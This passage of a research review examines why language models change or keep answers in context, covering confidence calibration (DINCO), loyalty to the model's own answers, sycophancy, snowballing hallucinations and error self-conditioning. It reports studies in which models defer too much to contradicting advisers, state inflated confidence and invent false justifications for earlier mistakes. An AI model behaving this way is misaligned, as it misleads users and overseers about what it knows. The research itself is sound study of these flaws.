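Work on chat models' stated confidence has revived the idea that models rely on their context when they don't know the answer. This confidence is often useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

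Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, trace part of the problem to suggestibility, a model's tendency to believe a claim more because it appears in the context. A prompt that asks a model to rate a claim has to include the claim, and a model that knows nothing about the subject may take that as a reason to believe it. In their example, a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give a 60% chance that he was born in 1980 and also a 60% chance that he was born in 1990. They add that this may not be strictly irrational, because the two ratings respond to different prompts.

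To test the idea, they took ten candidate answers from Qwen3-8B for each of 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had the model rate each answer separately with P(True). They then corrected for candidates that meant the same thing and added up the ratings for each question. Only one of several conflicting answers can be right, so the total should not exceed 1.

Different explanations of the model's errors predict different totals. If the model recognises when it doesn't know the answer, it should give every candidate a low rating in those cases, and totals should be lower for questions it gets wrong. If its errors are firm misconceptions, totals should be similar whether it is right or wrong. If ignorance makes it suggestible, it should accept several conflicting answers, and totals should be higher for questions it gets wrong.

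The mean and median totals were both higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some wrong answers had totals near 0, as one would expect if the model recognised its ignorance, but others had very high totals. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found the same pattern with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA (a set of harder factual questions) and in biographies. Many right answers also had totals above 1, which they attributed to educated guesses that happened to be correct.

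### Dividing by the total

Their method, DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), uses the total to correct the rating. Suppose suggestibility multiplies the model's underlying confidence in every answer to a question by the same factor b. If those confidences add up to 1, the ratings add up to b, so dividing a rating by the total recovers the underlying confidence.

In an invented example, a model answers that the largest lake in Sweden is Vättern and rates this answer 0.9. When asked about each of the other lakes separately, it rates Vänern 0.8, Mälaren 0.7 and Hjälmaren 0.6. The four ratings total 3.0, so DINCO lowers the model's confidence in Vättern to 0.9 / 3.0 = 0.30. Another model answers Vänern with a rating of 0.9 and gives the other lakes 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Its ratings total 1.00, so its confidence stays at 0.9. DINCO never divides by less than 1, so a low total cannot raise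 a rating. This covers the case where the model finds none of the listed answers plausible.

The rival answers usually come from beam search, which tracks several of the most likely answers at once and so produces a list of different ones. A separate small model checks which answers imply or contradict each other. Rivals that duplicate one another then share their weight, and a rival compatible with the main answer gets little weight. Without this check, the division leaves calibration worse than making no correction.

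One of the real questions was what a character in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" and rated it 1.00. It also gave 1.00 to a bomb and to a stash of drugs, 0.99 to a jar of pickles and 0.92 to a set of keys, but only 0.01 to a pair of binoculars. The weighted total was 5.91, which cut its confidence in the gun to 0.17. The model was roughly right, since the official answer is "A machine gun". The low score reflects the model's knowledge better than the accuracy of its answer, because a model that rates a bomb just as highly has probably guessed from the type of film.

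GPT-4.1 produced a more extreme case when asked how many years a certain man served as Mufti of Tunisia. It gave every whole number from one to ten a confidence of at least 80%, and gave most of them 100%.

DINCO's final score is the average of the corrected rating and self-consistency, which is the share of independently sampled answers that agree with the main one. If half of the sampled answers in the invented example were Vättern, the final score would be (0.30 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.40.

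### How much the correction helps

Wang and Stengel-Eskin measured expected calibration error. They sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. A lower error means better calibration.

| Model and task | Plain rating | Rating divided by total | Self-consistency | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
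| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.171 | 0.236 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.129 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.164 | 0.220 | 0.089 |
| Qwen3-8B, biographies | 0.433 | 0.191 | 0.162 | 0.076 |
| Gemma 3 4B, biographies | 0.527 | 0.123 | 0.197 | 0.172 |

On average, DINCO's error was lower than the best competing method's by 0.077 on TriviaQA, 0.092 on SimpleQA and 0.055 on biographies. The best competing method was the probability the model had given to its own answer on the two question sets, and self-consistency on biographies.

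DINCO made ten calls to the model per question, five for rival answers and five for samples. Self-consistency still did worse on TriviaQA with 100 samples, which took 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model gives an answer, but they add little if it gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. Asking the model about the alternatives can still show that it would have accepted those too.

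Not all of the gain comes from correcting for suggestibility, since half of the score is self-consistency. Division alone helped in four of the five rows above but made calibration worse in Qwen3-32B. This may mean that assuming one common factor for all answers fits some models badly. Division still slightly improved that model's ranking of right answers above wrong ones, from an AUC of 0.862 to 0.880.

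*CaliDist* (2026) describes a method closer to the own-answer shift. It adds related but irrelevant or contradictory information to the prompt, asks the question again, and adjusts the model's confidence based on how much the answer and its probability change.

### Other reasons to accept a claim

DINCO doesn't measure the effect of suggestion directly. The model rates each claim only when the claim is in the prompt, so there is no earlier rating to compare with, and the total can also exceed 1 for other reasons. Wang and Stengel-Eskin mention one that Zhu and Griffiths proposed in 2024, which is that a model may use the same starting probability for every claim it can't judge. If that probability were 0.3, the ratings for ten unfamiliar, incompatible answers would total 3, even if seeing a claim did nothing to make it more believable. Such a total would still suggest ignorance, but it wouldn't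 show how the model reacts to an answer in its context.

Context can also make a model more likely to accept a claim that the context doesn't contain. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), five models judged statements about wind energy after reading material on other subjects that neither stated the false claims nor gave evidence for them. All five accepted more false claims than they did without the material. Acceptance of false claims rose by 14 percentage points more than acceptance of true ones, though the models already accepted about 89% of true claims, which left little room for an increase. So a model's agreement with a false claim may depend partly on the surrounding text.

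Persuasion experiments record a model's answer before trying to change it. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that models with lower initial confidence were easier to talk out of their answers, as the ignorance view predicts. But asking for a confidence score along with the answer made models less resistant on average in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, so measuring confidence can itself change how easily a model is persuaded.

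### When models abandon what they know

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) found in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* that models often abandon answers they know, which would not happen if only ignorance made them shift. The researchers sampled 15 answers per question from Fanar1-9b, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B under three conditions: with no supporting passage, with a correct one, and with one that another model had rewritten to mislead. They then examined the questions that a model answered correctly more than 60% of the time without a passage but less than 40% of the time with the misleading one.

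On these questions, the models had the knowledge but switched to wrong answers. Their epistemic uncertainty, measured from raw token scores, was concentrated at low values for those answers, most sharply in Gemma. Correct passages that turned wrong answers into right ones had a similar effect on confidence, so low uncertainty after reading a passage didn't indicate whether the passage was true.

However, the prompt told the models to answer only with facts from the sources and to say they didn't know if the sources were insufficient. A model that followed this instruction had to give the false answer, even if it knew the correct one. The experiment therefore shows that a shift can reflect obedience, but it doesn't measure how easily the same models would give up a known fact without that instruction. The false passages also weren't the models' own earlier answers.

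As with Pythia, the models' activations held more information about whether an answer was correct than the models' ratings of their own answers did. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Zhou and colleagues detected correct answers with AUCs of only 0.53 to 0.60 using P(True), the kind of rating that DINCO starts from. Probes that averaged activations over several tokens reached 0.73 to 0.76.

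### Wrong but not uncertain

The TriviaQA study uses correctness as a stand-in for knowledge, so it counts a lucky guess as knowledge and a firm misconception as ignorance, even though the model may show no sign of doubt about the misconception. If a model gives the wrong answer, Vättern, a confidence of 0.9 and the three other lakes 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, DINCO leaves the 0.9 unchanged. The in-context learning test wouldn't cover this case, because Ahdritz and colleagues tested only tokens on which the small model was already unsure.

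Such errors are not rare. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) removed the supporting text from 400 questions and found that the model consistently gave the same wrong answer to 41 of them, all of which it had answered correctly with the text. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) attributes many confident errors to false information stored in the model, and recommends using outside sources or editing the model's knowledge to fix them.

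### Whose answer is it?

Neither test, in its main form, presents an answer as something the model said earlier. The hint in the in-context learning test looks like a separate document, and DINCO puts the answer in the user's message as a "candidate answer". The results therefore show how models react to claims in general, but they don't measure whether a model sticks to an answer because it gave that answer earlier.

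Wang and Stengel-Eskin tried one variant that comes closer. To save computation, they left each rival answer in the model's own turn, where the model had generated it, and had the user ask whether "your answer" was correct. Calibration error was slightly lower than with the standard method in two models and slightly higher in two others. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell in all four, by 0.013 to 0.045. So the method still works when the model appears to have given every rival answer. But half of each score comes from self-consistency, which the change doesn't affect. The comparison also covers only final scores, so if the models rated all the answers more generously in their own turn, dividing by the total would have hidden it.

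## The view that a shift shows loyalty to the model's own answer

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to reconsider its answer to a factual question. The model changed its answer far less often when the answer was visible than when it was hidden. The researchers concluded that the model favours the answer because it is the model's own.

They compare this to choice-supportive bias in people, which *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) defines as "the systematic attribution of positive traits to chosen options". For example, someone who picked one of two similar flats may later remember it as the sunnier one. The bias also affects simple perception. In a 2007 experiment that Kumaran and colleagues cite, people made a two-way choice about the direction of a field of moving dots, then estimated the exact direction.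 Their estimates leaned toward their first choice. One explanation is that people commit to a choice and stop tracking the alternatives, which saves effort and keeps them consistent.

### How it differs from sycophancy

Self-commitment is sometimes called sycophancy toward self, but it can have the opposite effect to ordinary sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as echoing a user's false claim, such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", and counts only cases where the model gives the right answer to a neutral prompt. Suppose a model names Vänern as the largest lake in Sweden and the user objects that it is Vättern. A sycophantic model switches to Vättern, while a self-committed one stays with Vänern. The two tendencies can't be distinguished when the user agrees with the model, because both lead to the same reply.

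In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. They placed each of the four options in the model's message or in the user's, and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. On average, six open models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the option was in their own message, depending on how they expressed their confidence. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

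As in the tests of DINCO, the ratings for rival answers added up to more than 100%. The total averaged between 135% and 243% when the answers were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they were in the model's. The models were therefore suggestible in both cases, but more so when the answer appeared to be their own.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note that sycophancy would make a model more confident in the user's answers. However, the user in these prompts doesn't vouch for the answer. The message presents it as part of a "multiple-choice question (with answer)", as in a textbook, so a sycophantic model would have no user opinion to agree with.

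### Hiding the first answer

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma latitude questions in which the wrong option was off by half. Gemma chose correctly about three times in four, then gave a final answer with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx".

The second prompt included advice supposedly from another language model, but the researchers wrote it themselves. The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's, disagreed with it or was blanked out, and the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as between 50% (no better than guessing) and 100%. Two ways of displaying Gemma's own answer, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy made 36 versions of the prompt. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in every version.

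The researchers measured Gemma's confidence by the probabilities it gave to "a" and "b", rescaled to match how often it was right. They could record its confidence in the first answer and then ask again as though it had never answered. This isn't possible with people, who remember what they said.

Averaged over all the advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when that answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21. The last column of the table compares Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal Bayesian who starts from Gemma's initial confidence and trusts the adviser's stated accuracy.

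| Adviser | First answer | Gemma changed its answer | Confidence compared with ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | Hidden | about 12% | 0.00 |
| No advice | Visible | 0% | +0.21 |
| Agrees | Hidden | near 0% | +0.05 |
| Agrees | Visible | 0% | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | 85.0% | −0.30 |
| Disagrees | Visible | 39.2% | +0.09 |

The 12% figure follows from the overall average. The effect of seeing the answer is clearest in the rows without advice, where advice could not also affect Gemma's response. Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right when its answer was hidden, but when the answer was visible, it never changed the answer and was overconfident by 0.21.

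The larger Gemma 3 27B behaved similarly. So did o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, which changed 18.1% of visible answers and 42.6% of hidden ones. Without advice, GPT-4o changed only 0.7% of visible answers and 35.2% of hidden ones. But when the adviser disagreed, this gap nearly disappeared, and GPT-4o changed 83.8% of visible answers and 87.9% of hidden ones. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed than when it disagreed. The researchers concluded that the model could not follow the advice, so they did not analyse it further.

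### Is it really loyalty?

If seeing any answer made the model more likely to keep it, the answer's source wouldn't matter. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by telling the model that the original answer came from another language model of similar size. The model then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference. Both this prompt and the original one made keeping the answer the default by saying that the model could change it "if you want", so that wording alone can't explain why the model kept its own answers.

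This result is the best evidence for the loyalty view, because a rational model would do the reverse. Another model's answer may contain information that Gemma lacks, whereas Gemma's own answer adds nothing new. However, the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, and some of the difference may be due to that remark, since the prompt included no such remark about Gemma's own answers.

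A model might also copy the visible answer without considering the question again. To test this, the researchers gave the model a very easy task, choosing which of two two-digit numbers was even, and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers but only 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it was taking the question into account.

This rules out blind copying, but it also shows that loyalty is limited. When the model knew the answer, it usually abandoned a wrong one planted in its own turn, as the ignorance view predicts. Supporters of the loyalty view could reply that the model may not have treated the planted answer as its own. The remaining quarter isn't a pure measure of loyalty either, because the average includes cases in which the model also received advice.

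Text in the context may also outweigh what a model learned in training. To test this, the researchers made up 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the earlier answer were in the context. The model still changed its earlier answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%). The comparison isn't entirely even, because the model could reuse its earlier answer directly but had to find the right city in a long list, and it got only 76% of these questions right.

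### Why a visible answer spoils a test of knowledge

When Gemma could not see its first answer and received no advice, the rate at which it changed its answer fell almost linearly as its initial confidence rose. Whether a model repeats its answer when asked again without seeing the first one is therefore a useful sign of how sure it is.

This sign disappeared when the answer was visible. Without advice, Gemma kept every answer, whether it had been nearly certain or almost guessing. Someone who asks a question twice in one conversation could easily mistake a repeated answer for a sign of knowledge. Asking again in a new conversation avoids the problem.

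The own-answer shift can vary even when the model's choice stays the same. But if seeing an answer always raises that answer's probability to nearly 1, the shift is about 1 minus the initial probability and adds no information beyond that probability.

### Too much weight on disagreement

A model that was simply loyal to its answers would also be slow to accept criticism. Kumaran and colleagues found the opposite. If a model's confidence in its answer is p and an adviser with accuracy r picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

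p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r).

With p = 0.8 and r = 0.7, opposing advice should lower confidence from 0.80 to 0.63, which is not enough to justify switching. When Gemma's answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average by 2.58 times as much as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall to 0.37 and it would switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma raised its confidence by only about 1.1 times the correct amount. Opposing advice had 3.40 times the correct effect on Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 times on GPT-4o.

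With two options, a Bayesian switches answers only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. An adviser who is right half the time provides no information and shouldn't change anyone's mind. But Gemma usually switched to the answer of such an adviser unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential. They don't think ordinary sycophancy explains everything, because they would expect a sycophantic model to give too much weight to agreement too. They propose two tendencies, one to stay with a visible answer and one to overreact to contradiction. In Gemma the two partly cancelled out. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma's confidence was 0.30 too low if its answer was hidden, but 0.09 too high if it was visible.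 In GPT-4o the reaction to contradiction was stronger, and its confidence was 0.25 too low even when it could see its answer.

### Holding on to known facts

Seeing its own earlier answer can also help a model keep that answer when it is correct. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used two-step facts, such as the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Família, and kept only those for which the model could complete each step and the whole statement. After the model had answered correctly on its own, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. In one version, "(answer submitted)" replaced the model's first answer.

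| Model | Adopted the wrong answer, own answer visible | Adopted the wrong answer, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% |

This is a problem for the simplest form of the ignorance view, which implies that an earlier answer should make little difference when the model knows the fact. Qwen3.5-4B knew all of these facts but gave in on most of them when its own answer wasn't shown.

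The results don't show that models gave in less often because the visible answer was their own. A visible correct answer also breaks the transcript's unanimity, and the same sentence from a fourth agent might have helped as much. Llama instead gave in more often when it could see its answer. It was also the only model whose earlier answer appeared in a normal assistant turn, while the others read a plain transcript that labelled them "Agent 1". Ni and Zou describe these comparisons as exploratory.

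### Opinions and moral judgments

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin. They then had it rate him as a leader, with instructions to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. Its ratings still moved in the direction of the essay. The average ratings after positive and negative essays were 3.8 standard deviations apart, a much larger effect than in similar experiments with people.

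Any text that praises Putin might have this effect, whoever wrote it. Lehr and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, based on the finding that people's attitudes shift more when they believe they chose to write the essay. In half of the 900 conversations, they told GPT-4o which kind of essay to write. In the rest, they told it that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful. The gap between positive and negative essays was 3.2 standard deviations without the choice and 4.2 with it. Differences in essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, did not explain the larger gap.

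In the commentary *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues object that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can have extreme effects on a model that has nothing like a self. Lehr and colleagues respond in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they never claimed the model was sentient, and that new data refute the objection.

The mention of a choice is relevant, however, because someone who chooses to praise Putin is more likely to admire him than someone who has to. A model that has learned how people write could predict this difference without any loyalty to its essay. Neither experiment presented the same essay to GPT-4o as someone else's work, which would test ownership more directly.

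In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then showed each model a position it had not favoured, described it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI, and checked whether the model now preferred it to its original choice. GPT-4o did so in 91% of cases when the position was presented as its own, 44% when it was presented as the user's and 17% when it was presented as another AI's. Most of the effect came from the word "your" in "your previous answer".

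The effect was much weaker in the five newer models, which adopted between 12% and 42% of the positions presented as their own. They still adopted these more often than positions attributed to another AI, by 5 to 27 percentage points.

When the researchers then argued for the model's original choice, seven of the eight models still preferred the planted position in 26% to 47% of the cases where they had adopted it. This share didn't depend on whom the position was attributed to. In GPT-4o, it was about 24% for all three sources. Attributing a position to the model made the model more likely to adopt it, but no more likely to keep it afterwards.

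Moral dilemmas are also a favourable case for the loyalty view. The height of a mountain doesn't depend on what the model said before, but if the question is what the model thinks is right, its earlier judgment is relevant, and repeating it is not necessarily a mistake.

### Snowballing hallucinations

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) had already described the idea that models defend their own mistakes. In its best-known example, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not a prime number and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is 9685. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, in which an early mistake leads a model to make further false claims that it can recognise as false when asked about them separately.

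Researchers tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified that answer. When the researchers showed each model its false justifications in a new conversation, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%.

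These figures may overstate the models' knowledge. Every claim in the check was false, so a model that tended to answer no would have done well without knowing the facts. The results also varied by task, with ChatGPT rejecting 97% of its false flight connections but only 37% of its false factors.

Still, many of the false claims arose because the models had to answer before doing any of the work, not simply because they lacked knowledge. A model can't test whether a large number is prime in the single step that produces its first word. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question reduced the error rate to 4% for GPT-4 and 9% for ChatGPT. GPT-4 could still recognise about 95% of its remaining mistakes.

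Many current models reason before they answer, so they do not have to commit to an answer with their first word. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compared models' direct answers with their answers after full written reasoning, and found that the reasoning often still led to the same wrong answer. This may not be loyalty either, since a model that strongly prefers an answer can reach it twice without the first attempt influencing the second.

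Zhang and colleagues favour a simpler explanation of snowballing, which fits the ordinary-context view. After "No, 9677 is not a prime number", the natural continuation is a pair of factors. Since 9677 is prime, any factors the model gives will be wrong. In its training text, such statements were mostly true and followed by correct factors, so training did little to teach the model to retract one. GPT-4 did retract its first answer, but only in a few cases.

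On this explanation, the early words limit what can sensibly come next, whoever wrote them. But later work suggests that authorship may matter. It describes a "self-correction blind spot", in which models overlook errors in their own output that they would correct in a user's text. The snowballing experiments can't settle this, because the false "Yes" or "No" always came from the model. A model asked to complete someone else's false answer might have invented the same factors.

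## The view that a shift is ordinary learning from context

A language model continues the patterns in its context. Given "Sweden: Stockholm, Norway: Oslo, Finland:", it writes "Helsinki" without being told that the list is about capitals. Researchers call this in-context learning. A model's earlier answers can affect later ones in the same way, even if the model knows the subject and has no preference for its own work.

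A model that repeats errors can be predicting well. Suppose 95% of the people who write quiz answers on the web are careful and get 1% of them wrong, while the other 5% are careless and get 30% wrong. A predictor that has seen none of a writer's answers should give the first a chance of about 2.5% of being wrong. After one wrong answer, the chance that the writer is careless rises to 61%, and the chance that the next answer is wrong rises to 19%. After two wrong answers in a row, the chance that the next is wrong is 29%. The predicted error rate rises because the wrong answers are evidence that the writer is careless, so it can rise even if the predictor knows every correct answer.

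If models work like this, an error on one question should make errors on unrelated questions more likely. The ignorance and loyalty views give no reason to expect that. A wrong answer about a Swedish lake contains no information about the capital of Norway, and a model asked about Norway for the first time has no earlier answer to defend.

### Early evidence

Errors do spread this way in computer code. In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had CodeGen, a family of code-writing models, complete a function in each of 100,000 Python files from public repositories. When the existing code used an undefined name, the 2-billion-parameter model made the same kind of error in 26% of its completions, nearly eight times as often as otherwise. For a rarer formatting error, the rate rose from about 0.1% to 21%.

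The model had not written the faulty code, so a tendency to stick to its own earlier answers can't explain this. But the result is only a correlation, and certain errors may be more likely in some files than in others. About three quarters of the undefined names appeared in files that had contained none, so context was far from the only cause.

Planting answers in a model's earlier turns gives cleaner evidence. In a 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 answered simple questions, such as whether apples are red or blue, after a series of planted wrong answers. One or two made little difference, but after ten, it chose the wrong word about 70% of the time under most of the instructions tested. When the instructions told it to be as accurate as in its previous answers, its error rate exceeded 90% after only four wrong answers.

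### A running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that supplies all the knowledge a model needs. The prompt lists 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user gives one word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

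The main tests used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all replying without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

This could happen without self-conditioning, because a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about an even chance of making a mistake within 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy turn by turn, counting a reply as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This accuracy fell as the conversation went on, so the models were getting worse at the same simple step.

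The drop in accuracy could have come from the length of the conversation rather than from the model's earlier errors. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with their own, written in the same format and with a chosen share of wrong totals. They then compared accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier reply is correct, a drop since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy drops further when more of the replies are wrong, the errors must be responsible, because the length hasn't changed.

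Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose.

Larger models handled long histories better, but they did not handle errors in those histories better. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but became less accurate as the researchers added errors to it. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning increased with model size. This fits their explanation, since larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of a text.

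Ignorance is a poor explanation for these results. The list of numbers stayed in the prompt throughout, and the models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a number or only add two numbers. A wrong total at turn 40 contains no information about the value of the word at turn 100. At most, the models were uncertain about what kind of replies the conversation called for, like the predictor that cannot tell whether a writer is careless.

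Loyalty to an answer doesn't explain the effect either, because each turn requires a new number. A supporter of the loyalty view could say that the model is loyal to a character instead. Sinha and colleagues describe the effect similarly, as a drift "toward a personality that makes errors". But a model can drift this way just by predicting what such a character would write next.

The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a counter that only goes up by one at each step stays accurate where the running total fails.

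Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using records of failed attempts by AI agents. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because the researchers looked for agents that kept repeating their mistakes, and an agent may also repeat a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it.

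### Models that reason before they answer

Qwen3 models stopped self-conditioning when they reasoned before each reply. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models' reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, may have weakened their habit of continuing the text in the most likely way. Another reason they suggest is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models thought about each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

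Ordinary Gemma 3 models were told to think step by step, but they soon stopped reasoning when the history contained only bare answers, because they were continuing the pattern of their earlier replies. The researchers then added artificial reasoning to the history, and errors in that history still made later errors more likely.

Telling Gemma 3 models to check their previous total first helped in the early turns, but the checks soon filled up their context. Qwen3 models with reasoning gained almost nothing from this and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing only the most recent turns clearly helped models that didn't reason, and is possible here because the task requires only the latest total.

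### Wrong drafts of the same problem

Reasoning gives less protection when the context contains a failed attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, two sets of knowledge questions, a code comprehension test, and the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The models attempted each problem either from scratch or after reading one or two wrong drafts. The prompts with drafts included instructions to check each one step by step, say whether it was correct and then write a new solution.

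The drafts came from the three open models that did best on each task. The researchers kept only problems that these models had solved at least twice and failed at least twice. The table shows how often some of the models were right. HMMT is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Task | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
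| Gemini 3 Pro | HMMT 2025 | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | HMMT 2025 | 91% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 61% | 49% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | HMMT 2025 | 59% | 21% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA | 58% | 36% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B | Game of 24 | 78% | 43% | 25% |

The losses vary much more widely than the 10 to 20% that Cheng and colleagues give in their summary. Several open models lost more than 30 percentage points on some tasks, while GPT-5 and Gemini lost little or nothing. They tested these stronger models only on mathematics, with 10 to 21 problems per set, so small differences mean little.

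Models were affected even by drafts they hadn't written. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, was among the worst affected, although all the drafts it read in this test came from other models. All the drafts were also in the user's message, not in the model's own turn.

Ignorance could still explain part of the loss. The problems were hard, and a model that is unsure of the answer has some reason to trust a plausible solution. But that reason disappears if the prompt says the draft is wrong. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompts that said several times that the draft was incorrect and told the model not to copy the draft's answer.

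The warning helped in many cases but seldom restored the accuracy models had without a draft. With the warning, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 43% without the warning and 78% when it saw no draft. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 17.5% with or without the warning and 52% when it saw no draft. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the warning (25%) than without it (44%).

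MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, was the exception. On it, five of the six models did better when given a draft marked as wrong than when given no draft, perhaps because the warning ruled out one of the options.

The researchers also analysed separately the replies in which the model had judged the draft to be incorrect. This selection should favour the model, because one that can find the error in a draft is probably better able to solve the problem. In these cases, Nvidia's Nemotron models often did better than they did without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still scored only 28.5% on AIME 2024.

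### Inherited mistakes

Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to measure how much of a draft remains in the new answer. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers at the tips and the arithmetic operations where the branches meet. The researchers counted how many changes, such as replacing a plus with a minus, would turn one tree into another.

Models wrote answers closer to a wrong draft when they had read it than when they hadn't. This remained true when the prompt marked the draft as wrong and when the researchers removed a sentence that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas from it. It was also generally true when the model had rejected the draft. This shows that a model can reject an answer and still follow the approach that produced it. The similarity isn't necessarily an error, since a failed attempt may be close to a correct solution.

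This can make repeated revision harmful. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell when it revised its own answer several times, but rose when the most common answer from independent attempts was used instead.

Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it found an error in a draft. With a wrong draft in context, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still short of the 52% it achieved without one. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts, which normally help models a great deal.

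### Why the findings on reasoning differ

One paper found no effect of earlier errors and the other found a large one. Both tested Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on, so the difference more likely comes from the tasks. In the running-total task, the earlier replies were just numbers that answered other turns, and the models could reason without discussing them. In the drag experiments, the draft was a worked solution to the same problem the model had to solve, and the prompt included an instruction to go through it.

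The instruction to check the draft was not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B scored 61% on HMMT 2025 without a draft, 53% with a draft but no instruction, and 49% with both. Nemotron-32B did worse on GPQA without the instruction than with it.

The difficulty of the problem probably matters too. A model can easily redo an addition, but it may have no better approach to a competition problem than the one already in its context. Reasoning therefore seems to protect a model from old errors that it can set aside, but much less from a plausible attempt at a problem it finds hard.

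### Sycophancy as learning from context

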